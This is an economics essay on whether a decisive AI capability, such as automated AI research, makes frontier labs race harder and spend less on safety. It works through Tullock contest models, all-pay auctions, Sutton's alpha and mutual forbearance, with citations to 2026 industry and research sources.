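# Does a single decisive capability make the AI race more intense and riskier?

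## What a decisive capability is, and how economists model a contest

Frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, compete in several markets at once. Three labs might each sell a chatbot, a coding tool and a video generator. If a lead in one market doesn't help a lab in the others, each market has its own winner. But if the lab with the best coding model can use it to build better versions of its other products, it wins those markets too. Coding is then a *decisive capability*, meaning one whose leader goes on to win most of the value in all the other markets.

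People disagree about whether any capability is decisive in this sense, and about what would follow. Some expect labs that believe a capability is decisive to race harder and spend less on safety. Others argue that a lab can do well in a market of its own, or point to models in which a more concentrated prize makes contestants try less hard. The dispute mixes three questions: how many resources a lab puts into advancing capability (its *racing intensity*), how likely the race is to end in catastrophe, and how much safety work labs do on the decisive capability itself.

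Coding and AI research are the usual candidates. Labs make AI models by writing software and running experiments, so a model that does this work well speeds up the making of its successor, while a better video generator does little for the next one. In *recursive self-improvement*, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. The economist Li Gan builds this loop into a model of competing labs in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The period he models runs from an "Automated Coder", a model that automates machine learning engineering, to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. He assumes that research runs ten times as fast at the end of this period as at the start on the same computing power, though nobody has measured that factor.

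### The size of the prize, its concentration, and decisiveness

Someone who calls a capability decisive may mean that the prize (the money at stake) is large, that the winner takes nearly all of it, or that a small lead is enough to win. *Prize concentration* is how much more the winner gets than the losers. *Decisiveness* is how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. A decisive capability, as defined above, raises prize concentration. Despite the shared word, it need not raise decisiveness. For example, the leader in coding might take every market even if luck largely determines who leads.

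The size of the prize, the winner's advantage and decisiveness can each change separately. Suppose the three markets together yield $120 billion a year, of which the leading lab gets 100 and each of the other two gets 10. If demand grows and every lab earns 10 more, the size of the prize rises to 150, but the winner still gets 90 more than a loser. If demand instead stays flat and the leader takes all of its rivals' customers, the split becomes 120, 0 and 0. The size is still 120, but the winner's advantage has grown from 90 to 120. Decisiveness can change even when the payouts stay at 100, 10 and 10. If businesses used to stay with a familiar supplier but now test every new model and move to the best one within weeks, a slight edge in quality gives a lab much better odds of winning the 100.

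Gan's model has the same separation. Each surviving lab has its own value, the winner gets an additional amount, and a separate parameter sets how much arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning.

### The Tullock formula

Economists call this kind of rivalry a *contest*. Each side spends resources to raise its chance of winning a prize, and cannot recover them whether it wins or loses. *The theory of contests*, Corchón's survey of the field, lists five ingredients: the contenders, the actions open to them, the prize, a function that turns actions into chances of winning, and a function that gives the cost of each action. His examples include elections, lawsuits, lobbying and patents. Here the contenders are labs, and their actions are spending on research. In the example above, the labs compete for a prize of 90, because each lab gets 10 even if it loses.

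The function that turns efforts into chances is the *contest success function*. The one in widest use comes from Tullock's *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980, reprinted in 2001), a study of people who spend money to capture a privilege such as a monopoly. Write x for a contestant's effort, n for the number of contestants and r for decisiveness. Contestant i then wins with the chance

p_i = x_i^r / (x_1^r + x_2^r + … + x_n^r)

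which is its own effort to the power r, divided by the sum of everybody's efforts to the power r. If all efforts are equal, everybody has the same chance whatever r is. The exponent matters once somebody is ahead. Take a lab that spends twice as much as each of its two rivals:

| Decisiveness r | Chance of winning for the lab that spends double |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 41% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 59% |
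| 3 | 80% |
| 10 | 99.8% |

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, calls the exponent the "mass effect parameter". He also notes that p can be read as a contestant's chance of winning the whole prize or as its share of the prize. If p is an AI lab's market share, a higher r by itself divides the market more unequally, so decisiveness becomes a kind of market concentration. The two are distinct only if p is a chance of winning.

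One way to justify this formula is to assume that the quality of a lab's model equals its effort multiplied by a random factor, and that the best model wins. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, credit Hirshleifer and Riley with the basic result. With two contestants and exponentially distributed luck, each contestant's chance of winning equals its own effort divided by total effort, which is Tullock's formula at r = 1. Another family of distributions gives the formula for any r and any number of contestants. The higher r is, the less luck matters. Jia and colleagues describe contests with a low r as "noisy", and at r = 0 the contest is a lottery in which effort has no effect.

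Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, derived the formula from a list of conditions instead. In Corchón's account of the proof, any positive effort must give some chance of winning, more effort must raise a contestant's own chance and lower the others', and the contestants' names must not matter. If a contestant drops out, the remaining ones must keep their chances in the same proportion to each other, and the absent contestant's effort must not affect them. If the chances must also stay the same whether effort is counted in dollars or cents, only Tullock's formula meets all the conditions.

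Corchón doubts the condition about dropping out. He describes a league of three teams in which Team 1 and Team 2 each take the title half the time, depending on how Team 1 fares against Team 3. Without Team 3, Team 1 always takes the title. Similarly, if the third lab draws its customers mostly from one of the other two, its exit could help that rival far more than the other. Tullock's formula can't represent this.

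### How much each lab spends

A lab with effort x_i can expect a profit of V·p_i − x_i, where V is the prize. It raises its effort until the last dollar brings in exactly one more dollar of expected winnings. Taking the derivative of the expected profit and setting it to zero gives

V · r · x_i^(r−1) · (sum of the rivals' x^r) / (sum of all x^r)² = 1

Now let all n labs be alike and choose the same effort x. The rivals' sum is (n − 1)x^r and the total is n·x^r, so most of the powers cancel:

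V · r · (n − 1) / (n² · x) = 1, and therefore x = r(n − 1)V/n²

Corchón gives the same result for r up to 1, with an added term for the cost of a unit of effort. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no contestant gains by changing only its own effort.

With three labs, a prize of 90 and r = 1, each lab's effort is 2 × 90/9 = 20. Each has a one in three chance of winning, which is worth 30, so its expected profit is 10. If one lab changes its effort to 19 or 21 while the others stay at 20, its expected profit falls to 9.98. At r = 1.5, each lab's effort rises to 30, so together they spend the whole 90 and each has an expected profit of zero.

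In the same example, growth that gives every lab 10 more leaves effort at 20, because each lab gets the extra money whether it wins or loses. If the leader also takes the rivals' last customers, V goes from 90 to 120 and effort rises to 26.7. If faster switching by customers raises r from 1 to 1.5, effort rises to 30 with no new money in the market.

Effort depends on r and V only through their product, so raising r from 1 to 1.5 has the same effect on effort as raising the prize from 90 to 135. We therefore can't tell from the labs' spending alone whether concentration or decisiveness has increased. Gan has the same problem, because the share of computing power that labs devote to research determines only the product of his two parameters. He has to assume a value for the prize to calculate the other.

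Merging the three labs' markets for chatbots, coding tools and video into one contest does not by itself change how much they spend, at least if they care only about expected profit. Suppose that the markets are separate contests, each with a prize of 30, and that r = 1 in all of them. Each lab then spends 6.7 in each market, or 20 in all. If one capability merges them into a single contest for 90, each lab still spends 20. Effort rises if the labs now compete for money that used to be safe (the 10 that each loser kept), or if a lead counts for more than it did in the separate markets. Anyone who argues that a decisive capability speeds up the race has to say which of these happens.

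The formula for effort holds only while r is at most n/(n − 1), which is 2 for two labs, 1.5 for three and about 1.1 for ten. Above that limit, each lab's expected profit, V/n − r(n − 1)V/n², is negative. A lab would then do better to spend nothing, so the labs cannot all settle on the same fixed effort. Three labs at r = 1.5 are exactly at the limit. If two of them spend 30, the third expects to break even if it spends 30 or nothing, to lose about 1.5 if it spends 15, and to lose about 1.9 if it spends 45.

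### Rent dissipation and the all-pay auction

A *rent* is the gain that a privileged position brings, and Dickson et al. describe *rent dissipation* as the total cost of the fight relative to the value of the rent. In early work, dissipation was complete, a view that Higgins, Shughart and Tollison sum up in *Free entry and efficient rent seeking* as a dollar spent to capture a dollar. Tullock thought this "not necessarily true", because the average and marginal costs of effort can differ. With the three labs at r = 1, the last dollar each lab spends brings in one dollar, but the 20 it spends in total brings in 30, so a third of the prize is left over.

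In the solution above, the labs together spend r(n − 1)/n of the prize. Even at r = 1, when a lead counts for little, this is half the prize for two labs, two thirds for three and nine tenths for ten.

For AI labs, dissipation describes lost profit, which is not necessarily waste. Corchón separates contests that yield nothing for society, such as a fight over a monopoly licence, from contests with a useful by-product, such as research and development. He also lets the prize grow with the contestants' total effort. Suppose that three labs compete with r = 1 for a prize that starts at 90, and every dollar of research adds half a dollar to it. Each lab then spends 40 instead of 20, the prize grows to 150, and each lab's expected profit is still 10. So a lab may spend heavily because research enlarges the market, as well as to take the market from its rivals.

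As r grows without limit, the contest becomes an *all-pay auction*, in which the highest effort always wins and the losers still pay their bids. A lab that puts in 10 percent more effort than each of two rivals wins 35 percent of the time at r = 1, 56 percent at r = 10 and 98 percent at r = 50. Hirshleifer notes that Lanchester's equations of military combat, in which the larger force always wins, are the same limiting case. Economists have also used the all-pay auction to model patent races, according to Jia and colleagues.

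No fixed effort is stable in an all-pay auction. If all three labs spend 50 on a prize of 90, any of them can win by spending 51. If they bid each other up to 90, each loses 60 on average and would rather stay out, but once two have stayed out, the third can win with almost nothing. Suppose instead that each lab picks its effort at random, so that the chance of spending less than x is the square root of x/90. A lab that spends x then beats both rivals with probability x/90 and wins x on average. It breaks even whatever it spends up to 90, so no lab has a reason to change. In this equilibrium, a lab spends less than 10 a third of the time, between 10 and 40 another third, and more than 40 the rest.

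Average effort is 30, as it was at r = 1.5, and the labs together spend 90 on average. In any single contest, the total can be well below or well above the value of the prize. Economists call spending above that value overdissipation, and it is the subject of *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests*. Labs can therefore spend more in total than the prize is worth even if they all act rationally, provided that each committed its money before it knew what the others would do.

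### Ratios and differences

In Tullock's formula, a lab's chance of winning depends only on the ratio of efforts. At r = 1, a lab that puts in 2 units of effort against a rival's 1 wins two times out of three, but a lab that puts in 21 against 20 wins only about 51% of the time. Hirshleifer's alternative, a logistic curve, depends only on the difference in efforts, so a lead of 1 unit gives the same odds in both cases. Skaperdas derived each form from its own set of conditions, and neither is more correct in general.

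The ratio and difference forms differ most when a side spends nothing. Under the ratio form, that side is certain to lose if its opponent spends anything. Two sides that both spend nothing therefore can't stay that way, because either could go from an even chance of winning to certainty by spending the smallest amount. Under the difference form, a side that spends nothing still has some chance. Hirshleifer gives an example with a prize of 100 and a low mass effect, in which both sides spend nothing, each expects 50, and neither gains by starting to fight. In another example, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first spends about 66, and the second spends nothing but still has a 7 percent chance of winning.

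Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to fit contests on an open field with full information, and the difference form to fit contests where there are refuges, information is poor and the winner is left tired. A *niche*, a market where a lab can profit without leading in every capability, is such a refuge. Gan uses the difference form for AI labs, with arrival dates in place of efforts, so a month's head start improves a lab's odds by the same factor whether the race takes one year or five.

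## The view that one decisive capability makes labs race harder

A niche protects a lab only while no rival can get into it. Some people expect automated AI research to give the leading lab a way into every niche, and they expect labs that see this coming to race harder and neglect safety. Their argument has five premises:

1. A lab that automates AI research speeds up its progress in every other capability.
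2. The lab's lead grows faster than rivals can copy its advances.
3. The value of all AI markets therefore goes to the lab that leads in AI research.
4. Labs put in more effort when the prize is larger, when the winner takes more of it, and when a small lead is more likely to win it.
5. The extra effort leaves less for safety.

Each of the people below asserts part of this chain, and premise 3 gets the least support in their own words.

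### Faster research and a growing lead

Premise 1 depends on recursive self-improvement. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe this loop as growth in a lab's research workforce. Frontier labs employ thousands of researchers today. They estimate that once AI systems match human experts at about today's running costs, one lab's existing computing power could run the equivalent of millions of researchers. The coauthors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, so people at two competing labs have publicly claimed that automating AI research would offer "a major competitive edge in the AI industry".

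Chan and colleagues don't extend premise 1 to every capability. An AI system can quickly test a change to its own code, but progress in biology might have to wait for slow and costly experiments. They also list four obstacles that could hold the loop back: new ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks are hard to automate, and training runs take months. They think the loop could overcome all four, but they call the evidence preliminary.

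In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says premise 1 is already true. He writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, "driven primarily by AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI". Marina Favaro and Jack Clark are more cautious in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). They report that AI already speeds up the lab's work, but they call full recursive self-improvement "not inevitable", since people are still better than AI systems at choosing which problems to work on.

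*How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives an illustrative estimate of how fast the loop could run. It estimates that, at full speed, getting from an Automated Coder to an AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would take one and a half years. Someone who accepts this estimate accepts premise 1 in nearly its broadest form.

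Premise 2 concerns the gap between labs. A faster loop widens that gap even if the follower stays the same number of months behind. Suppose that the work each lab's AI researchers can do doubles every six months, and that one lab is six months ahead. The leader then always gets twice as much research done as its rival. If the doubling time shrinks to three months for both labs and the rival still reaches each stage six months later, the leader gets four times as much done. At a doubling time of one month, it gets 64 times as much done. In general,

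leader's output / follower's output = 2^(lag / doubling time)

GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the paper by Chan and colleagues, claims that such an acceleration could "transform modest AI capability leads into decisive ones". It says that actors' checks on each other could erode, including those of companies as well as states.

Copying works against premise 2 by shortening the lag. If the lag and the doubling time both fall from six months to one, the leader's advantage stays at a factor of two. Premise 2 is true only if the doubling time shrinks by a larger factor than the lag. Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can't shoot up without limit unless the time for one round of the loop rapidly approaches zero, which is one reason to doubt premise 2.

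The AI Futures Project also argues that slowing American labs would slow Chinese ones, because Chinese labs would have weaker models to steal or to distil (to train their own models on the outputs of better ones). This argument depends on followers copying much of what leaders do. Chan and colleagues likewise allow that the spread of capabilities could preserve checks on power. Favaro and Clark expect that if one lab paused alone, another would become the front-runner, so on their account a lab can still lose its present lead.

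### From a lead in research to every market

A lab with the best model for every task would win all the markets only if customers switched to its model and it had enough computing power to serve them. A law firm that has built its records around a rival's product may stay with that rival even when a better model is available. Premise 3 is therefore a claim about customers as well as AI. The claim that a lab would gain a "major competitive edge" is weaker, and Favaro and Clark make no claim about which lab will win the other markets.

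*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) comes closer to premise 3 for companies. The three, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, write that extremely rapid progress would probably widen the gaps between companies, and that a company far ahead in strategically important areas could use its position to undermine competitors. They treat this case as speculative, and add that followers often do better than pioneers because they can learn from the pioneer's research without paying for it.

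The boldest version of premise 3 is about states. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) traces it to writers such as Nick Bostrom and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argue that whoever first builds superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, could take over the world. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* appeared in June 2024, when, by Anthropic's account, its best model could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Rendall and colleagues also cite analysts who think espionage would make any such advantage short-lived. In his essay, Amodei also worries about losing a lead to another country, and insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

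### The race and what it does to safety

Premises 4 and 5 have clearer advocates. Askell and colleagues argue that the more a company gains from being first, the more it loses by taking time over safety. If being first brings little advantage, they expect less of a race to the bottom. So they assert both premises conditionally, and they acknowledge that being first may bring no advantage in AI.

Favaro and Clark assert premise 4 when they explain why a pause would be hard to enforce. They write that the temptation to cheat would be enormous "because whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". They say only this about premise 5: without global coordination, companies and governments will have to decide about safety under competitive pressure.

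Amodei holds a general form of premise 5, that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom, which makes the risks of AI more acute. Ordinary competition for customers could have this effect even without a decisive capability. In a November follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called the race to the bottom "very real" but argued that a careful lab can counteract it, because rivals copy safety practices that attract good staff.

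Two researchers who left Anthropic in 2026 were blunter. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, quotes Jacob Coxon's warning that companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and Joe Benton's that they were "underinvesting in safety". In these quotations, neither researcher says that labs behave this way because one capability will decide every market.

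### Raising the prize and raising decisiveness

Tullock's formula can be used to test premise 4. With three equal labs, each lab's effort is 2rV/9, where V is the difference between winning and losing and r is decisiveness. Suppose each lab earns $30 billion a year in its own niche, and the three compete for a fourth market worth another $30 billion. If the winner also takes the niches, it gets all $120 billion and the others get nothing. The table gives the results in billions of dollars.

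| Situation | V | r | Effort per lab | Expected profit per lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niches are safe | 30 | 1 | 6.7 | 33.3 |
| Winner takes the niches | 120 | 1 | 26.7 | 13.3 |
| Winner takes the niches, and a small lead counts for more | 120 | 1.5 | 40 | 0 |
| Winner takes the niches, but luck mostly picks the winner | 120 | 0.25 | 6.7 | 33.3 |

Each lab's effort quadruples when the niches become part of the prize, even though customers spend no more than before, because each lab can now lose money that it used to earn safely.

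Raising decisiveness (r) from 1 to 1.5 increases effort by half. Raising it further adds little, because even in an all-pay auction average effort is no higher than at r = 1.5. Doubling V, by contrast, always doubles effort.

In the last row, the winner takes everything, yet the labs spend the same amount as when their niches were safe. If breakthroughs in automated research depend mostly on luck, a concentrated prize doesn't necessarily make anyone work harder. Premise 4 therefore holds in the formula only when r times V rises.

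Under premise 2, a lead grows faster than rivals can copy it, so a small early lead is more likely to win, which raises r. Under premise 3, the leader in AI research takes the other markets, which raises V. Someone who accepts premise 2 but rejects premise 3 should still expect somewhat harder racing, because a small lead would count for more even in a contest over a single market.

All this assumes the labs are evenly matched. A lab that has fallen far behind may give up instead of racing harder, and the leader may ease off too. Askell and colleagues note that the further ahead a front-runner is, the less reason it has to trade safety for speed. So if premise 2 is true, the pressure to race should be greatest while the labs are still close, before any of them has the growing lead.

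### Why a lab leaves its niche

Consider a lab that is happy with its $30 billion. It has no wish to build the best coding model, and its customers are loyal. It doesn't need to be certain that the leader will take its niche before it joins the race. Write q for the chance that winning the contest lets the leader take the other two niches. A lab that wins then expects 60 + 60q in total, and a lab that loses expects 30 − 30q, so

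V = (60 + 60q) − (30 − 30q) = 30 + 90q

and each lab's effort is 6.7 + 20q. Every ten percentage points of risk add $2 billion a year to what each lab spends. At a one in four chance of losing the niche, the contented lab already spends $11.7 billion, up from 6.7.

Suppose that the niche is certain to fall and that the contented lab still spends only its old $6.7 billion while the other two spend $26.7 billion each. It has a one-in-nine chance of winning and expects a profit of $6.7 billion, half of what it would expect if it matched them. If it spends nothing, it loses its niche for certain. Its rivals reason the same way, and together the three labs now expect $40 billion in profit, down from $100 billion when the niches were safe. All three would prefer to go back to their old spending, but a lab that did so alone would do worse.

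A niche need not fall all at once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that each choose at every moment how fast to advance. A firm with capability A, facing a rival with capability B, earns profit at the rate

e^(αA − βB)

where α and β are positive and α is the larger. The firm's own progress raises its profit, and its rival's progress lowers it. Measure capability so that a firm at full speed gains one unit a year, and let β be 0.3. A firm that stands still while its rival runs at full speed loses 26 percent of its profit in the first year and 59 percent within three.

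Fudenberg and Koh add a risk of disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk is zero while the more capable firm stays within what safety research can handle, and it grows as that firm goes further beyond that limit. When the risk is low, both firms race in the only equilibrium of the simplest kind they study. When it is high, pacing (going no faster than safety allows) is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other. So the threat to a niche does not always produce a race, even between firms that care only about profit.

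In the same model, both firms would be better off pacing than racing if the yearly disaster rate from racing is at least (1 − g)(α − β), where g is the speed of safety research as a share of a firm's full speed. If α is 0.5, β is 0.3 and g is 0.5, this threshold is 10 percent a year. If β rises to 0.4, the threshold falls to 5 percent. When an advance mostly takes money from the rival, the two firms together gain little from racing, so a smaller risk is enough to make racing worse than pacing for both. They may race anyway, because each can still gain by advancing while the other waits.

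Secrecy makes restraint harder. Labs use their newest models internally before they sell them. Fudenberg and Koh find that a longer delay between internal use and sale makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. A lab in a niche might not learn that a rival has automated research until the rival's product reaches the niche lab's customers.

Anthropic's restraint in late 2026 fits this reasoning. According to Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the company promised not to use each frontier model for research on improving later models for 14 days after training it. Häggström thinks this is absurdly little. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei proposed a law requiring every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days. A lab that fears losing its place can be expected to accept a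 longer wait if its rivals must wait too, though Anthropic described the 14 days as an experiment and a first step.

### Do spending limits already settle the matter?

Labs can't always spend as much as a formula predicts, because investors provide only so much money, and chip factories and power grids deliver only so much computing power. Favaro and Clark name chip production and grid expansion among the possible limits on AI progress. If labs already spend all they can get, a more decisive prize can't make them spend more, so premise 4 seems to have no effect.

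One reply is that the limit on money depends on the prize, because investors will offer more if the winner takes more. According to Chan and colleagues, frontier AI companies are already deploying more capital, as a share of US GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. The limit on chips is harder to move. If factories can't make more chips this year, extra money mostly raises their price, and labs get about the same total computing power.

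A better reply is that, even with this limit, labs can move computing power to capability research from serving customers and working on safety. Suppose a lab divides 100 units in proportion to how much it values each use, giving 60 to customers, 30 to capability and 10 to safety. If a more decisive prize doubles the value of capability research, the lab shifts to about 46, 46 and 8. It does almost a quarter less safety work, even though it cares about safety as much as before. If its supply could grow by 30 percent, it would keep safety at 10 units, although safety's share would still fall to about 8 percent. A fixed supply therefore makes premise 5 stronger. If all three labs make the same shift, each still has a one in three chance of winning.

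The example assumes that a lab cuts back on serving customers and on safety in equal proportion. A lab could instead protect safety and serve fewer customers, though it would then earn less to pay for its next model. Theory doesn't determine which of the two a lab would cut.

The AI Futures Project's proposals would regulate how labs divide their computing power. One would require a lab to use at least 70 percent of its computing power for outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5 percent for advancing capability. The group wants the safety research published because it doubts that a regulator could otherwise tell it from capability research. In its projections, the group assumes that the safety research speeds up capability progress as much as another 5 percent of computing power devoted to it would. A lab that reports a constant safety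 share may therefore still have moved resources towards the race by choosing safety projects that also make its models more capable.

### Which premises need evidence

All three premises are empirical. Premises 1 and 2 depend on how much faster research goes when AI systems do it and on how quickly rivals catch up, neither of which follows from contest theory. Even if both premises are true, premise 3 still depends on how readily customers in each market switch to a better model.

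Premise 4 follows from the formula for equal labs if r times V rises. Whether either factor has risen in the AI industry is an empirical question. Premise 5 follows by arithmetic only if a lab cannot get more computing power and does not divert any from serving customers. Otherwise, the premise depends on what the lab actually cut.

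## The view that many profitable niches soften the rivalry

Customers might not all switch to the leader's model. A hospital wants accurate records of patients' visits, a film studio wants convincing video, and a bank wants to repair forty-year-old software. If a different lab does each job best, all three labs can be profitable without having to win everywhere.

People who expect many profitable niches also expect a milder race, for two reasons. A lab's own customers are safe, so it doesn't have to fight for them. Other labs' customers are hard to win, because the model they use already suits them. A lab that cares only about expected profit gains as much from another $30 billion whether or not it already has $30 billion, so holding a rich niche doesn't reduce its appetite for more. A niche softens the rivalry only by protecting the lab that holds it or by making other niches hard to attack.

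### Amodei's comparison with cloud computing

In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said he expected AI to have several winners rather than become a monopoly. Companies like Facebook dominate through network effects, where each new user makes the service more useful to everyone else. AI reminded him more of cloud computing, in which companies rent out the computers in their data centres. Three or perhaps four companies share that market because few others have the money and skill to enter it, and a new entrant would push down the profits that had attracted it.

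He expected AI models to differ more than cloud services do. He said Claude, GPT and Gemini are good at different things, and even at different types of coding. Customers therefore have some reason to stay with a lab when a rival cuts its price.

Amodei also relied on the Cournot equilibrium, an old economic model in which each firm chooses how much to sell. Suppose that customers would pay $100 for the first unit and $1 less for each further unit, and that each unit costs $10 to supply. With three equal firms, the price settles at $32.50, well above cost, and with thirty it settles at about $12.90.

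This explains how three labs could all make money, but it doesn't show that they would stop racing, because the Cournot model does not include research spending. Amodei himself said that companies would compete to push their research budgets up. High margins may even encourage this, since they make each captured customer worth more.

The limits he sees on research spending have little to do with niches. A lab that used all its computing power for training would have no revenue to buy more the next year, and one that trained nothing would fall behind. He used an even split as an illustration. If a lab spends $100 billion a year on computing power, raising the share for training from 50 to 70 percent gives it only a slightly better model, and the extra $20 billion might earn more elsewhere. That is a good reason to stop at 50 percent if a slightly better model wins slightly more customers,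 but not if a small lead wins most of the market.

Fear of bankruptcy restrains labs too. They buy computing power before they know how much customers will want. Amodei said that even a slight miscalculation could bankrupt Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). But this fear would also slow a lab in a winner-take-all race.

Amodei himself raised the counter-argument that if AI models can build new AI models, that ability could spread until no company in any industry has a lasting advantage, though he placed this far in the future. He accepts that automated research speeds up progress everywhere, but he doesn't expect one lab to end up with every market.

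### When research spending concentrates an industry

The economist John Sutton studied a more general version of this question in *Technology and Market Structure* (1998). He asked why some industries that spend heavily on research have a few giant firms while others have many small ones. His explanation uses a number he called alpha. *Technological concentrations*, a review of the book in Times Higher Education, describes alpha as a firm's power to benefit from its research spending.

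Suppose a newcomer spends K times as much on research as the industry's biggest spender. Let *a* be its profit before research costs, as a share of the industry's current sales. Alpha is the largest value of *a*/K over all K.

Suppose that the industry sells $100 billion a year, and that a newcomer could earn $40 billion by doubling the biggest research budget. Alpha is then at least 40/100 divided by 2, or 0.2. If the leader spent only $15 billion, a newcomer could spend 30, earn 40 and come out ahead. Newcomers stay away only if the leader spends at least $20 billion. The leader also has to pay for that research out of its own sales, so it must have at least a fifth of the market. In general, if F is the leader's research spending and S is the industry's sales,

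leader's sales ≥ F ≥ alpha × S

If the industry's sales triple, the leader has to spend at least $60 billion, and its minimum share is still a fifth. Growth makes the leader spend more without necessarily making room for more firms. If instead doubling the biggest budget would earn a newcomer only $4 billion, alpha could be as low as 0.02, and the market would have room for up to fifty equal-sized firms.

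Alpha depends on how much research improves a product, and on how many customers the improvement draws from products on other research paths. Sutton's example of a low alpha was the flowmeter industry. Flowmeters measure how fast a liquid or gas moves through a pipe, and their makers use different physical principles. A magnetic flowmeter works only with liquids that conduct electricity, so its maker can't win over an oil company however much it spends on research. Firms in such an industry spread out over many paths.

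His example of a high alpha was colour film. Photographers wanted much the same thing from any film, so a firm that made a better product could take customers from all its rivals. Film makers had to raise their research spending to keep up, and only a few, including Kodak and Fuji, survived.

Sutton's result sets a minimum level of concentration for industries with a high alpha, but an industry with a low alpha may still be concentrated for other reasons. The reviewer in Times Higher Education admired the book but saw problems in fitting neat theories to messy evidence. Alpha is also hard to measure, because economists rarely observe a newcomer that spends several times as much as the leader.

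The AI market Amodei forecasts looks more like the market for film than the one for flowmeters. He expects only three or four labs, and he expects a lab that stops training new models to lose its customers. If models differed as much as flowmeters do, a small firm could survive for years by selling one good model to one kind of customer. The survival of several labs is therefore weak evidence that the race is mild, because costly escalation also leaves a handful of survivors.

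### Splitting the prize and separating the rivals

Tullock's formula shows how much separating labs into niches changes their spending. In the earlier example of three equal labs, with r = 1 and a prize of 90, the prize can be split into three niches of 30. If n labs contest each niche, each spends 30(n − 1)/n² there.

| Labs contesting each niche | Niches each lab contests | Total spending per lab | Expected profit per lab |
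|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 15 | 15 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 30 |

The top row shows that splitting the prize does not reduce spending by itself. Spending falls only when fewer labs compete in each niche, and most of the fall comes when the last rival leaves. Anyone who argues that many niches soften the rivalry therefore has to show that the labs are in different ones.

The zero in the last row covers only spending that takes customers from rivals. A lab alone in its niche would still do research that pays for itself, for instance by making its product useful to more people.

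Many niches soften the rivalry only if something also keeps rivals out of each one, because a lab that spends nothing on its niche loses it to any rival that spends a dollar. Suppose a lab must pay a fixed cost to enter a niche, such as hiring salespeople and meeting hospital regulations. If n labs then compete for a niche worth V, each expects a profit of V/n² before the entry cost. With V = 30, that is 7.5 for two labs and 3.3 for three. Each niche therefore has one lab if entry costs more than 7.5, two if it costs between 3.3 and 7.5, and all three if it costs less than 3.3.

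A niche therefore becomes less safe from rivals as its value grows. If entry costs 10, a niche worth 30 is safe. If its value doubles to 60, a second lab expects to gain 15 from competing, which is more than the entry cost, so it enters. The two labs then spend 15 each in a niche where the first lab used to spend nothing. This is a problem for the view that many profitable niches soften the rivalry, because large profits attract rivals.

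The three niches also need to be about the same size. Suppose coding is worth 70 of the 90 and two small niches are worth 10 each. Even if nobody contests the small ones, three labs competing for coding spend 15.6 each, more than three quarters of what they spent on the undivided prize.

### Rivals that meet in many markets

Labs might also stay out of each other's niches for fear of retaliation. Economists call this *mutual forbearance*, and Bernheim and Whinston analysed it in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (1990). US antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to divide up markets, so each lab would have to decide independently to stay out.

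Take two labs, each alone in a niche that earns it 30 a year. If one invades while the other spends nothing, it earns about 60 that year. Its rival then fights back in both niches, and each lab earns 15 a year from then on. Write δ for what a dollar next year is worth to the lab today. Holding back pays if

30/(1 − δ) ≥ 60 + 15δ/(1 − δ), and therefore if δ ≥ 2/3

A lab that values next year's dollar at 67 cents or more stays at home.

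The second niche doesn't make the truce easier to keep. If the labs had only one niche and kept the truce, each would earn 15 a year. A lab that broke it would earn 30 for a year and 7.5 a year after that, so δ would still have to be at least two thirds for the truce to hold. Bernheim and Whinston proved that when firms and markets are identical and unit costs don't depend on scale, meeting in more markets doesn't help, because a firm that attacks will attack everywhere at once. Meeting in several markets helps when the markets differ. For example, a lab might be tempted to undercut a rival in private contracts, where the rival would be slow to notice, but hold back for fear of a price war in the public market for chatbots.

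A decisive capability weakens this restraint, because a lab that has lost for good can't retaliate. Suppose an invasion has a chance q of knocking the rival out, after which the invader earns 60 a year. Holding back then pays only if δ, the value a lab puts today on a dollar next year, is at least (2/3)/(1 − q). At q = 1/4, that is about 89 cents. At q = 1/3 or more, no lab is patient enough. Mutual forbearance therefore can't be used to rebut the claim that one capability decides everything, because it works only if that claim is mostly false.

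The labs do meet in many markets. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026), Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic and, along with Microsoft, sell it computing power, resell its Claude models and compete with it. CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that Google has committed to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, and that Anthropic has committed to buy about $114.5 billion of cloud computing from Google.

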